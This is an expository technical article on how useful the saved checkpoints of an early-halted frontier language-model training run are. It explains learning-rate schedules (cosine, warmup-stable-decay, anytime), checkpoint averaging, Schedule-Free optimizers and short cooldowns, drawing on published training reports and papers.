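# Usefulness of intermediate checkpoints when a frontier training run is stopped early

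## What a training run leaves behind when it stops

Training a large language model means adjusting the billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its behaviour depends on. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, this takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The developer saves copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, mainly so that a hardware fault does not destroy the work. If the run stops early, these checkpoints are most of what the developer has left. Their value depends on the stage the run had reached, what the files contain, and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

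### The stages of a run

A run begins with pretraining. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens, fragments of text roughly the length of a short word, and at each one the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true next token, averaged over the text. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 0.9 in natural logarithms corresponds to a typical probability of about 41%. In each training step, the software processes a batch of text, computes the gradient, which gives the change in every parameter that would lower the loss on that batch, and moves the parameters slightly in that direction.

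Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to specific, practical applications. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. The developer shows the model examples of good behaviour (supervised fine-tuning) and then often applies reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the outcomes, and training reinforces whatever succeeded. Most developers now add a mid-training stage between pretraining and post-training, with more specialised data and longer documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning.

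Few developers of leading models disclose the whole training process, but the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence does so in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model with about 379 billion parameters, of which it uses about 24 billion on any one token. It was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps, then mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion more. For post-training, the team used RL to train five separate copies, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged them into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning. Post-training took 13.3 days. Pretraining accounted for 89% of the tokens used before post-training (calculated from the published counts), so stopping at a random point in that data would most likely have left a model with little or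 no instruction training.

Mid-training can overlap with post-training, though. The K2 developers included instruction data and recordings of agents at work in mid-training, and *K2-Horizon* reports that the model then followed instructions at rates typical of fully post-trained systems. A run that stops after this kind of mid-training leaves a much more usable model than a standard base model.

### Counting the computation

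Training compute comes in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. The standard estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the software computes the gradient. For a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ counts only the parameters active on each token. The pretraining of the largest K2 model therefore comes to roughly $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP (again arithmetic, not a published figure).

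In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find how best to split a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute. The Chinchilla ratio is therefore about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, they projected 21.2 trillion tokens and $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

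Developers now train far beyond the Chinchilla ratio, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts recent production systems at hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter. The K2 model, with 32 billion parameters and 22 trillion training tokens, is well over 600. If its run had stopped halfway, it would still have trained on more than fifteen times as many tokens as the ratio prescribes. Passing the ratio doesn't make the halfway checkpoint a finished model, because the ratio describes how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data, and it was derived from runs that all ended as planned.

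### What a checkpoint contains

Running a model requires its weights, usually stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, and small files that describe the architecture and how to split text into tokens. The released weights of the largest K2 model occupy 758 GB, which is consistent with two bytes per weight.

Resuming training takes several times as much saved data. Each update to the weights is so small that rounding to 16 bits would erase many of them, so the software keeps a second copy of the weights at 32 bits. The usual training algorithm, Adam, also keeps an average of recent gradients and an average of their squares for every parameter, which it uses to smooth and scale each step. These averages are called the optimizer state. For a model with a trillion parameters, the sizes are as follows.

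| Item | Bytes per parameter | Size at a trillion parameters | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB | Running the model |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB | Resuming training |
| Adam's average of gradients | 4 | 4 TB | Resuming training |
| Adam's average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB | Resuming training |
| Step counters, place in the data, random-number state | almost none | negligible | Resuming training |

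The total is 14 TB, but using the model requires only 2 TB. *TierCheck* (2026) also gives 14 bytes per parameter, and *LLMTailor* (2026) says a full checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports a 1,863 GiB checkpoint for a 166.7-billion-parameter model, or 12 bytes per parameter. The checkpoint is smaller because the software leaves out the 16-bit weights and rebuilds them on loading. Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps one statistic instead of Adam's two, which saves four bytes for each parameter it trains, according to the formula in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025).

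Weights alone seem to be enough for a team to continue training, with some disruption, if it still has the data, the code and the chips. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls the optimizer state essential to a successful restart, and *LLMTailor* warns of loss spikes and noisy updates without it, but the K2 run suggests that "essential" is too strong. At 7.05 trillion tokens into pretraining, K2's developers discarded the optimizer state, kept only the weights, and raised the learning rate from near zero back to its peak over 1,000 steps, about 0.2% of the whole run. The loss averaged 0.88 before the break and 1.10 over the first 100 steps after it. The developers changed the training data at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from discarding the optimizer state. Training then continued for another 240,000 steps.

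A training run leaves a series of checkpoints. The K2 developers saved one about every 250 steps (8.4 billion tokens). They deleted most of the older ones, kept one roughly every 5,000 steps, and copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage.

### Why the planned end matters

For most of the past decade the usual way to set the learning rate has been the cosine schedule, which Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, trace to a 2016 paper by Loshchilov and Hutter. After a short warmup, the rate at step $t$ is

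$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min}\right)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ is the peak, $\eta_{\min}$ the floor, and $T$ the training horizon, the length of the run. $T$ sits inside the formula, so the developer has to choose it before the first step. With a floor at 10% of the peak, a common choice, the rate is still 55% of its peak at the halfway point. It is 23% at three quarters and reaches the floor only at $T$.

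Each training step is based on a sample of text, so its direction is partly right and partly an accident of the sample. A high learning rate moves the parameters quickly towards good values, but it also keeps this noise large, so the parameters jitter around those values without settling. Meterez and colleagues work this out for linear regression, a much simpler problem than language modelling, by splitting the error into a bias term (the distance still to travel) and a variance term (the jitter). Lowering the rate shrinks the variance, as does weight averaging, which takes the mean of the parameters over recent steps. Halfway through a cosine run, the rate has come down only part of the way, so without averaging the checkpoint still has noise that the second half of the schedule would have removed.

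The effect is large enough to have misled researchers. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that an influential 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule of 130 billion tokens for all its models. Losses measured partway through such a run are higher than the final losses of runs planned for the shorter length, so short training looked less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues say this contributed to the conclusion that developers should favour model size over data. In their own sweep, they identified the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute budgets, and every one of those runs was in the last 15% of its schedule at that point.

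In the warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD), the learning rate rises briefly, stays flat for most of the run, and then drops steeply in a final cooldown. In the version that Meterez and colleagues describe, the flat part lasts until 90% of the run and the cooldown takes the rest. The developer doesn't have to decide when the run will end until the cooldown starts. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-jp-4*, which describes a family of Japanese models, that they adopted WSD for this reason. Whenever they wanted a finished model, they copied the current checkpoint and cooled down the copy while the main run continued at the full rate. Without a cooldown, a checkpoint from the flat part is probably noisier than a cosine checkpoint of the same age, since its learning rate has not fallen at all.

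An anytime schedule has no planned drop in the learning rate. The rate either stays constant or falls ever more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the developer would use an average of recent parameters as the model. Meterez and colleagues require that such a schedule not depend on the training horizon and that it be competitive at any intermediate step with a cosine run tuned to end there. They report success in models of up to 300 million parameters. The K2 developers have already used a similar approach at larger scale. For all but the smallest model, they held the learning rate at its peak until the end of pretraining, then averaged a few late checkpoints (four, 1,500 steps apart, for the largest) and left the explicit decay to mid-training.

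### Three kinds of halt

Training runs usually stop because of a crash. *BitSnap* (2025) cites two machine crashes a day in the training of Meta's OPT model and eight a day for Llama 3.1. The software reloads the latest valid checkpoint, and the run repeats a few minutes or hours of work and then continues on its original schedule. The latest checkpoint is not always sound, though. In the K2 run, training resumed more than forty times from the checkpoint at step 200,500 and kept hitting loss spikes until engineers went back to step 200,000. A smooth recovery doesn't show how good the checkpointed model was, because no one had to use it for anything except resuming training.

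A developer who pauses a run chooses when to do it and can prepare. Planned breaks between phases of pretraining show some of the options. Liu and colleagues cooled their models down before switching to new data at 6.3 trillion tokens. The K2 developers made a similar switch without a cooldown because they intended to continue training immediately.

A stop order is a binding instruction from a public authority to suspend a training run or the development of a model. The authority sets the date, which may fall anywhere in the training schedule. The developer may not be allowed to use more compute for a cooldown, and may never get to resume. The checkpoint then has to be useful as it is, or as a starting point for further work that someone else decides on.

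There are three views of what the last checkpoint of a halted pretraining run is worth. One is that it is already a good model for the compute spent on it, at least if the developer used an anytime schedule and averaged the recent weights. Another is that it is nearly finished and needs only a cooldown, which takes a small part of the run; Liu and colleagues saw their evaluation scores climb rapidly as soon as each cooldown began. The third is that it is raw material, because most of what makes a model useful as an agent comes from later training, and the quality of the base model doesn't reliably predict the result. Two findings point toward this third view. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, found that scores on base models did not reliably predict scores after post-training. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining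 Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, found in small models that a shorter cooldown could make the base model worse but the fine-tuned model better.

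## The view that a run can stop at any point and leave a good model

If a checkpoint is already as good as any model the developer could have trained with the same compute, a halt loses only the training that remained. Meterez and colleagues make the best-controlled case that a training run can produce such checkpoints. They were considering developers who keep receiving new data and don't know when training will end, and they don't discuss orders to stop. But it is reasonable to infer that their results apply to a halted run, because nobody knew when that run would end either.

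Meterez and colleagues set two requirements for an anytime schedule. It must not depend on the training horizon, and at every step it must match a cosine run tuned to end there. The first is easy to meet, since a developer can keep the learning rate constant, but the second is difficult. They call the curve through the final losses of these cosine runs the cosine envelope. A single long cosine run clearly fails the second requirement, because when they tuned one for a long horizon and evaluated its earlier checkpoints, the losses were well above the envelope.

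If a run meets both requirements and stops at 40% of its planned length, its model is as good as one from a run planned for that length, but worse than the finished model would have been.

### How the method works

The developer raises the learning rate over the first few thousand steps (5,000 in the main tests) and then either holds it constant or lowers it slowly according to

$$\eta_t = \eta\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{t+\alpha}}$$

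where $\eta$ is the peak rate and $\alpha$ is a number of steps that the developer picks in advance. While $t$ is far below $\alpha$, the rate barely moves. Once $t$ is far above it, the rate falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. With $\alpha$ at 51,200, the value used in the main comparison, the rate is about 71% of its peak after 50,000 steps and 34% after 400,000 (arithmetic from the formula). The horizon $T$ appears nowhere.

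Alongside the weights in training, $\theta_t$, the software keeps a running average of them, $\bar{w}_t$:

$$\bar{w}_{t+1} = \tau_t\,\bar{w}_t + (1-\tau_t)\,\theta_t, \qquad \tau_t = 2^{-25/t}$$

The half-life of this average, the number of steps after which an old set of weights counts half as much, is $t/25$, or 4% of the steps so far. It grows from 4,000 steps at step 100,000 to 16,000 at step 400,000. Hägele and colleagues had earlier, in 2024, used a window of fixed length, which improved the model but left it worse than one trained with a cooldown.

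Training continues from $\theta_t$ and doesn't use the average. If the run stops, the developer uses $\bar{w}_t$ as the model. Meterez and colleagues kept five averages at once, with half-lives from 1% to 16% of elapsed steps, and the one with the 4% half-life always had the lowest loss. Each average takes as much memory as another copy of the weights.

A developer who kept no running average can still compute one after the halt, without further training, if enough recent checkpoints remain. Halfway through the largest K2 run, for example, an averaging window of 4% of the elapsed steps would have covered 9,000 steps, but the developers kept only about one older checkpoint every 5,000 steps. The average would have used one or two of those, plus any recent checkpoints the software had not yet deleted.

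### Why an average can replace a falling learning rate

The explanation comes from the split between bias and variance in linear regression. In a direction where the data vary with strength $\lambda_i$, the bias, or distance still to travel, shrinks roughly as

$$\exp\Big(-\lambda_i \sum_{s\le t}\eta_s\Big)$$

so progress depends on the sum of all the learning rates used so far. Lowering the rate slows this progress, and the directions in which the data vary least are the last to finish. A schedule that lowers the rate gives up some late progress on bias to reduce the variance, or jitter. With averaging, the developer can mostly avoid the trade. The rate stays high, so bias keeps falling quickly, and because the jitter pushes the weights in different directions at different times, much of it cancels in the mean.

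*WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company Ant Group, shows with simple algebra why averaging checkpoints resembles a cooldown. Suppose the developer saves ten checkpoints at even intervals under a constant learning rate and takes their plain mean. Every update made before the first checkpoint is in all ten, so it counts in full. An update made between the first and second is in nine, so it counts at 0.9, and one made just before the last counts at 0.1. The mean is therefore the model that the same updates would have produced if the learning rate had fallen linearly. More generally, if checkpoint $j$ has weight $c_j$ in the average, an update made just before checkpoint $i$ counts at $\sum_{j\ge i} c_j$. A developer can choose the weights to imitate any schedule in which the rate only falls.

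A real cooldown and an averaged run don't make the same updates. The cooldown computes later gradients at the less noisy weights it has already reached, while the averaged run computes them at the noisier weights of a model still training at the full learning rate. Tian and colleagues treat the updates as independent and ignore the optimizer state, so the equivalence is approximate, and only experiments can show how close it is.

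Meterez and colleagues go further for linear regression and work out how fast the rate should fall. They sort the directions in the data from the most variable to the least and assume that two quantities follow power laws:

$$\lambda_k \approx k^{-a}, \qquad \lambda_k (w^\star_k)^2 \approx k^{-b}$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data in the $k$-th direction and $w^\star_k$ is the best weight for it. The exponent $a$ describes how quickly the variation in the data falls off from one direction to the next. The exponent $b$ describes how quickly the useful signal falls off. Their Corollary 1 holds for $1 < a < b \le 2a$ and gives the best schedule as

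$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta}{t^{\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = 1 - \frac{a}{b}$$

With this schedule and an average over a fixed share of the run, the excess error after $N$ steps is at most of order $N^{-(1-1/b)}$. This matches the best known worst-case exponent for the problem, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The result also requires noise at least comparable in size to the signal and a base rate $\eta$ small enough for stability.

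For example, if $a = 1.5$ and $b = 2$, the rate should fall as $t^{-1/4}$. If $b$ is 3 instead, nearly all the signal is in a few strong directions that the model learns early, so the rate can fall faster, as $t^{-1/2}$. When $b$ is no larger than $a$, a lot of the signal is in weak directions that need a high rate for a long time. Zhang and colleagues had already shown that a constant rate with averaging is enough in that case. But when $b$ exceeds $a$, the best constant rate depends on the length of the run, so a constant rate isn't strictly an anytime schedule.

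The theory gives less guidance for language models than the formula suggests. Meterez and colleagues tried a constant rate and $\gamma = 1/2$. They chose $1/2$ because other researchers had found that the best learning rate for a run of $N$ steps shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, and didn't derive $\gamma$ from measurements of text. The theorem also leaves out constants that could matter a lot to someone whose run stopped early.

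### Testing the method on language models

Meterez and colleagues trained models of 150 million and 300 million parameters on C4, a standard collection of web text, without repeating any of it. They took 3.3 billion tokens as one Chinchilla length for the smaller model and 6.6 billion for the larger. For the baseline, they trained a separate cosine run at every doubling of length, up to 32 Chinchilla lengths for the smaller model and 16 for the larger. For each length, they tried several learning rates and several settings of Adam's average of squared gradients, and kept the best result. They compared these baselines with checkpoints from one long run of each anytime candidate. They also tested WSD by branching off the constant-rate run at 90% of each length and lowering the learning rate over the last 10%.

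With settings picked in hindsight, one run of each anytime schedule stayed close to the cosine envelope throughout, and so did the WSD branches. This shows only that such settings exist, since a developer can't pick them in hindsight. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test, choosing the settings with the lowest loss at an early checkpoint and evaluating the same run at every later length. Settings chosen at 4 times Chinchilla held up well. At 150 million parameters, the largest gap to the cosine envelope from that length onward was 0.0051 for the constant rate and 0.0041 for the inverse square root. A gap of 0.005 means that the typical probability assigned to the correct next token is lower by about 0.5% of its value. At 300 million parameters, both schedules beat the cosine runs at every length from 4 to 16 times Chinchilla.

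The drawback was a worse model at one Chinchilla length. Warmup takes up about 40% of a run that short, so this result is a poor guide to stopping late in a long run. A developer who plans a long run but has to stop very early would still get a worse model.

Their lists of the best settings help explain why the larger model did better. At 300 million parameters, the best settings at 4 times Chinchilla were also the best at 8 and 16 times, so the frozen run was the best one available. At 150 million, the best constant rate dropped from 0.003 to 0.001 at 8 times Chinchilla, but the frozen run stayed at 0.003. So the best peak rate seems to depend somewhat on the horizon, even though the formula doesn't contain it. The tested rates were roughly a factor of three apart, so the true shift could be smaller or larger. The theory also predicts that the best constant rate falls as the horizon grows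 when $b$ exceeds $a$.

Choosing settings this way would also be hard at frontier scale. A developer would have to train every candidate to 4 times the Chinchilla token count, about 80 tokens per parameter, and then continue with the best one. The constant-rate sweep for the smaller model had nine candidates. No developer is likely to train nine copies of a frontier model that far, so the settings would have to come from smaller models, and Meterez and colleagues didn't test whether such settings transfer to larger ones.

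Meterez and colleagues also tested whether the bias-variance account applies to language models. Larger batches make the gradient less noisy, so with a very large batch there should be little variance left to remove, and lowering the learning rate should only slow progress. They raised the batch for the 150-million-parameter model from 256 sequences to 4,096, well beyond the point where larger batches stop being efficient. The constant rate with averaging was then generally better than cosine at every length beyond one Chinchilla. The inverse square root schedule also beat cosine but trailed the constant rate. These results match the theory's prediction and make the main result seem less likely to be due to a lucky choice of settings. The researchers say no one would train this way in practice.

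### Optimizers with averaging built in

A related line of work puts the average inside the optimizer. Defazio and colleagues introduced Schedule-Free learning in 2024, and a version of it won the self-tuning track of that year's AlgoPerf competition for training algorithms. The method uses three sets of weights:

$$y_t = (1-\beta)\,z_t + \beta\,x_t$$
$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \gamma\,G(y_t)$$
$$x_{t+1} = x_t + c_{t+1}\,(z_{t+1} - x_t)$$

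The fast weights $z$ take steps at the full learning rate $\gamma$ (not the exponent above). The slow weights $x$ are the running average of $z$, with $c_{t+1}$ equal to $1/(t+1)$ in the simplest version. The software computes the step direction $G$ at $y$, a blend of $z$ and $x$ that is mostly $x$ because $\beta$ is usually around 0.9. The average therefore influences training, unlike in the method of Meterez and colleagues. The model to keep after a halt is $x$. The loss at $y$ is noticeably higher, so someone who mistook $y$ for the finished model would underestimate the run.

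Song, Baek and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most directly relevant to stopping a run early, in *Through the River*. They trained one 124-million-parameter model with Schedule-Free and another with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, both at a constant learning rate. At intervals, they gave a checkpoint from each run a short cooldown. The AdamW checkpoints improved sharply, while the Schedule-Free ones barely changed. The researchers explain this by comparing the loss to a river valley. Training makes lasting progress along the valley floor, but a high learning rate bounces the weights off the walls, and a cooldown lets them settle. In this picture, the Schedule-Free weights were already on the floor, so a cooldown had little to improve.

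This held only with good settings. When Song and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.95 to 0.5 or 0.1, a cooldown helped again. This is because $\beta$ also controls how far back the average reaches, and at low values the average includes too many old steps. At 0.95, half the weight falls on about the last 3.4% of steps. In the average that Meterez and colleagues settled on, half falls on the last 3.9% (both figures are calculated from the published formulas). Two groups tuning different methods arrived at nearly the same window, which is some evidence that a few percent of the run is about right for models of this size.

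The original method also did poorly with large batches, which is a serious defect for frontier training. Song and colleagues added a setting that controls the averaging window separately from $\beta$. With batches of 2 million tokens, their version matched the final loss of a cosine run.

Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, offers a different repair and the largest tests so far of this family of methods. He put back a momentum term (a short running average of gradients) that the 2024 version had dropped, which restored stability with large batches, and he set the step size automatically. His baseline was a linear decay of the learning rate, tuned separately at each scale. This is at least as demanding as cosine, which tied with linear decay or fell slightly behind it when he tuned both. The outcome depended on the length of the run:

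| Tokens per parameter | Model sizes | Against WSD | Against tuned linear decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 million to 2 billion | Better at every size | Better for smaller models, slightly worse for larger ones |
| 100 | 120 million to 2 billion | Better at every size | Better except at 2 billion |
| 1,000 | 120 million to 1 billion | Better in the 500-million-parameter comparison | Better, and at 120 million a linear-decay run needed 45% more training to catch up |

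The trend with length is encouraging, because frontier developers now train for hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, but the trend with size is less so, since the method fell behind linear decay at the largest size in both of the shorter settings. Defazio claims no advantage in final loss for short runs, but he considers the ability to stop at any time useful at every length. He also found that, after an initial phase, the loss followed a smooth curve of the form $a/\sqrt{t+b}+c$. For a 500-million-parameter model, he fitted the curve to the losses between 5% and 15% of the run and predicted the remaining losses almost exactly. On this evidence, a Schedule-Free run doesn't have the sharp drop in loss at the end that a developer would miss by halting a WSD run early.

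Defazio's long runs don't quite meet the requirements set by Meterez and colleagues, however. He raised $\beta$ gradually from 0.8 to 0.965 using a formula that includes the length of the run, so halfway through it would have reached only about 0.92. He reports that the method still beats scheduled training in long runs without this adjustment, so the dependence on run length looks mild. He also compared his intermediate checkpoints with those of a baseline run planned for the full length. His had lower losses, but this is a weaker test than beating a run planned to end at that point.

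### From small tests to a frontier run

Meterez and colleagues limit their conclusions to the two model sizes and the batch sizes they tried, and to AdamW without weight decay (which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step). They used one dataset and measured only validation loss on it, so they did not test whether the averaged models answer questions or write code as well as the models trained with a cosine schedule.

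The missing weight decay looks like the least serious of these gaps. It was a concern because weight decay keeps the weights at a roughly constant overall size, and the mean of several such sets of weights is smaller than any of them. Defazio saw the average shrink by about half, which disturbed training until he corrected the step size. In the method of Meterez and colleagues, the average doesn't affect training, so its shrinking can't disturb training in this way. Tian and colleagues used weight decay at a typical strength of 0.1, and their averages worked well.

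Scale is a much larger gap. The longest run of the 300-million-parameter model used about $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. A frontier run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would use about 500,000 times as much. Averaging has been tested on larger models, but the comparisons become less strict as the models grow.

Tian and colleagues started from a mixture-of-experts model with 1.4 billion active parameters that had trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. They trained one version on a further 400 billion tokens of high-quality text with a conventional learning-rate decay, and another on the same text at the constant rate, averaging its checkpoints afterwards. The best averaged model scored 1.3 points higher across their benchmarks than the best decayed one, and an advantage remained after supervised fine-tuning. This is a fair test of averaging against a cooldown because both versions had the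 same starting point and data. However, it covers only one stopping point and doesn't show how averaging performs without the final high-quality text.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a run of near-frontier size in which NVIDIA tracked checkpoint averages. The model has 12.7 billion active parameters and trained on 25 trillion tokens under a WSD schedule. During the long constant-rate phase, averages over the last 125 to 500 billion tokens scored 2 to 4 points higher on 12 benchmarks than the raw checkpoints. NVIDIA reported the best of three averages at each point, which slightly overstates the gain. When it used averages to imitate decays of 1 trillion tokens or more, they did no better than a real decay. NVIDIA still chose an average over 500 billion tokens as the base model for post-training.

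| Test | Active parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | How far below $10^{26}$ | What the averaged model was up against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meterez and colleagues | 300 million | 106 billion | $2 \times 10^{20}$ | 500,000 times | A separately tuned cosine run for every length |
| Defazio | 1 billion | 1 trillion | $6 \times 10^{21}$ | 17,000 times | A tuned linear-decay run of the same full length |
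| Tian and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 10.6 trillion | $9 \times 10^{22}$ | 1,100 times | A decay from the same checkpoint |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 12.7 billion | 25 trillion | $2 \times 10^{24}$ | 50 times | Mainly raw checkpoints from the same run |

(The FLOP figures are arithmetic from the standard estimate, $6ND$, for the largest run in each test.)

There is good evidence that averaging improves a checkpoint from a run with a constant learning rate, at close to frontier scale. The stronger claim, that the averaged checkpoint matches a run planned to stop at that point, has been fully tested only in very small models. The larger tests don't contradict it for short averaging windows.

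The large-batch result probably doesn't help much here. Its relevance depends on how a run's batch size compares with the point where larger batches stop being efficient, and that point rises with the amount of training data. If it grows with the square root of the data, as Meterez and colleagues approximate, their 262,000 tokens per batch would correspond to about 23 million for a 25-trillion-token run. NVIDIA used 25 million. This is a long extrapolation from a rough rule, but it suggests that large runs use batch sizes in the ordinary range, where anytime schedules roughly match cosine, rather than in the large-batch range, where they clearly beat it.

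The most important limit for a halted frontier run may be the use of a single dataset. The training data was C4 throughout, so a halted run and a run planned for the same length differed only in their learning rates. Large developers also change the data during training. NVIDIA switched to mostly high-quality text 80% of the way through its run, when it began to lower the learning rate. Under the same rule, a run planned for 12.5 trillion tokens would have switched at 10 trillion. If an order had stopped the actual run at 12.5 trillion, the model would have seen none of the final mixture, and averaging its checkpoints could not have made up for that.

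## The view that a halted model needs a short finishing phase

If a WSD run stops before its cooldown, the last checkpoint still has the noise that the cooldown would have removed. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, argue that the loss at this stage understates the progress the model has already made, and that a short cooldown makes that progress visible in the loss. Their paper is about why WSD works and doesn't discuss halted runs, but if they are right, a developer with a checkpoint from the constant-rate phase needs only a little more training to finish the model.

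Many developers would be in this position. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, call WSD popular in recent large-scale systems. Tian and colleagues list the large Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and ERNIE 4.5 among those trained this way, and Meterez and colleagues name another, Kimi K2.

### How a branch becomes a finished model

Zhai and colleagues used the same shape of schedule for vision models in 2022, and Hu and colleagues named it WSD in 2024, when they introduced MiniCPM, a family of small language models. Because the developer cools down a copy of a checkpoint while the main run continues, one long run can yield finished models of several training lengths. Each cooled copy, or branch, requires extra computation for the text it processes, since the main run still has to cover that stretch itself.

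The rate can fall in a straight line, but many developers now use a curve that Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, found to work better:

$$\eta(n) = \eta_{\max}\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{n-(N-N_{\text{decay}})}{N_{\text{decay}}}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the current step, $N$ the last step and $N_{\text{decay}}$ the number of steps in the cooldown. This "1 - sqrt" curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. The learning rate falls to 50% of its peak a quarter of the way through the cooldown, 29% at the halfway point and zero at the end.

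Liu and colleagues used this curve in the production run of their 8-billion-parameter Japanese model. They made three branches, which ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Each cooldown took 100,000 steps, or 210 billion tokens. The third branch became the starting point for the next phase of pretraining, so only the first two were extra. Together those two used about 420 billion tokens, or 4% of the model's pretraining total (calculated from the published settings).

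Cooling a model down after a halt requires training past the stopping point, whereas a planned branch has finished its cooldown by then. For a finished model at 2.1 trillion tokens, Liu and colleagues started lowering the learning rate at about 1.9 trillion. If an order had stopped their main run at 2.1 trillion, they would already have trained on those last 200 billion tokens at the full rate, and would have needed another 210 billion to cool down. The resulting model should be slightly better than the planned one, because it would have trained on more text.

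Ordinary WSD discards the cooled copy when training continues. Wen and colleagues tested a variant, WSD-S, that raises the learning rate again and continues from the cooled model. At sizes from 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters, a single run produced finished models at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. These performed about as well as separate cosine runs tuned for each length, and better than ordinary WSD on the same total compute. A developer who expects an order to stop, but isn't sure it will come, would therefore waste little compute by cooling down early if training were then allowed to continue.

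### Why the loss drops so quickly

Wen and colleagues used the river-valley comparison before Song and colleagues did. They split the loss into a river component, which depends on how far along the river the model is, and a hill component, which depends on how far up the valley side it is. During the constant-rate phase the hill component stays large, so the measured loss improves slowly even though the model makes good progress along the river. A cooldown lowers the loss by shrinking the hill component.

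A simple calculation shows why this can happen fast. Take one steep direction across the valley, with curvature $h$, and let $x$ be the distance from the river. In the quadratic model that Meterez and colleagues use, each step changes $x$ according to

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,x_t + \eta\,\xi_t$$

where $\xi_t$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. When $\eta h$ is small, the jitter settles at a level that adds about $\eta\sigma^2/4$ to the loss (a standard result for this equation). The extra loss is therefore proportional to the learning rate, and halving the rate eventually halves it. The adjustment takes on the order of $1/(\eta h)$ steps, which is short if the valley side is steep. How long the run has already lasted doesn't enter into it.

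The same equation shows why the developer can't skip the cooldown and set the learning rate straight to zero. With $\eta = 0$, $x$ stops changing and the model stays where it was on the slope. It needs more steps at a low but nonzero rate to come down.

The valley is a conjecture about language models, and the theorems behind it make strong assumptions, including a single river that turns slowly between much steeper sides. There is some direct evidence for it. Wen and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line between the weights of pairs of checkpoints. The loss dipped in the middle between two constant-rate checkpoints, as it would on a line across a valley, but fell steadily between two checkpoints from a cooldown. Hägele and colleagues also found a smooth fall between a checkpoint taken before a cooldown and one taken after it. The dip between constant-rate checkpoints helps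 explain why weight averaging works, since the midpoint of the line is the average of the two checkpoints.

Wen and colleagues also suggest where the valley comes from. Some tokens are nearly certain given what precedes them, often because they state a fact, while others could reasonably be any of several words. In a toy dataset where each token depends only on the previous one, the constant-rate phase learned the predictable tokens and the cooldown improved the uncertain ones. If large models behave similarly, which nobody has shown for a frontier model, a halted model would already have most of the facts it was going to learn by that point, and it would err mainly in how it spreads probability over plausible words.

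If a cooldown mostly reveals progress the model has already made, it should rarely change which of two similar models is better. Topollai and Choromanska compared runs with different warmup lengths and found that adding a cooldown largely preserved their ranking. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar result for eight models trained with different kinds of altered text.

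But the cooldowns in that second experiment barely helped. The loss changed by at most 0.017 in seven of the eight models, and fell by 0.086 in the other. These were 150-million-parameter models that passed over the same 75 million tokens many times, so overfitting was probably a bigger problem than noise, and lowering the learning rate doesn't fix overfitting. Developers who repeat their data heavily may therefore gain little from a cooldown, but the result is weaker evidence about runs on mostly fresh text.

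### How well a cooled model performs

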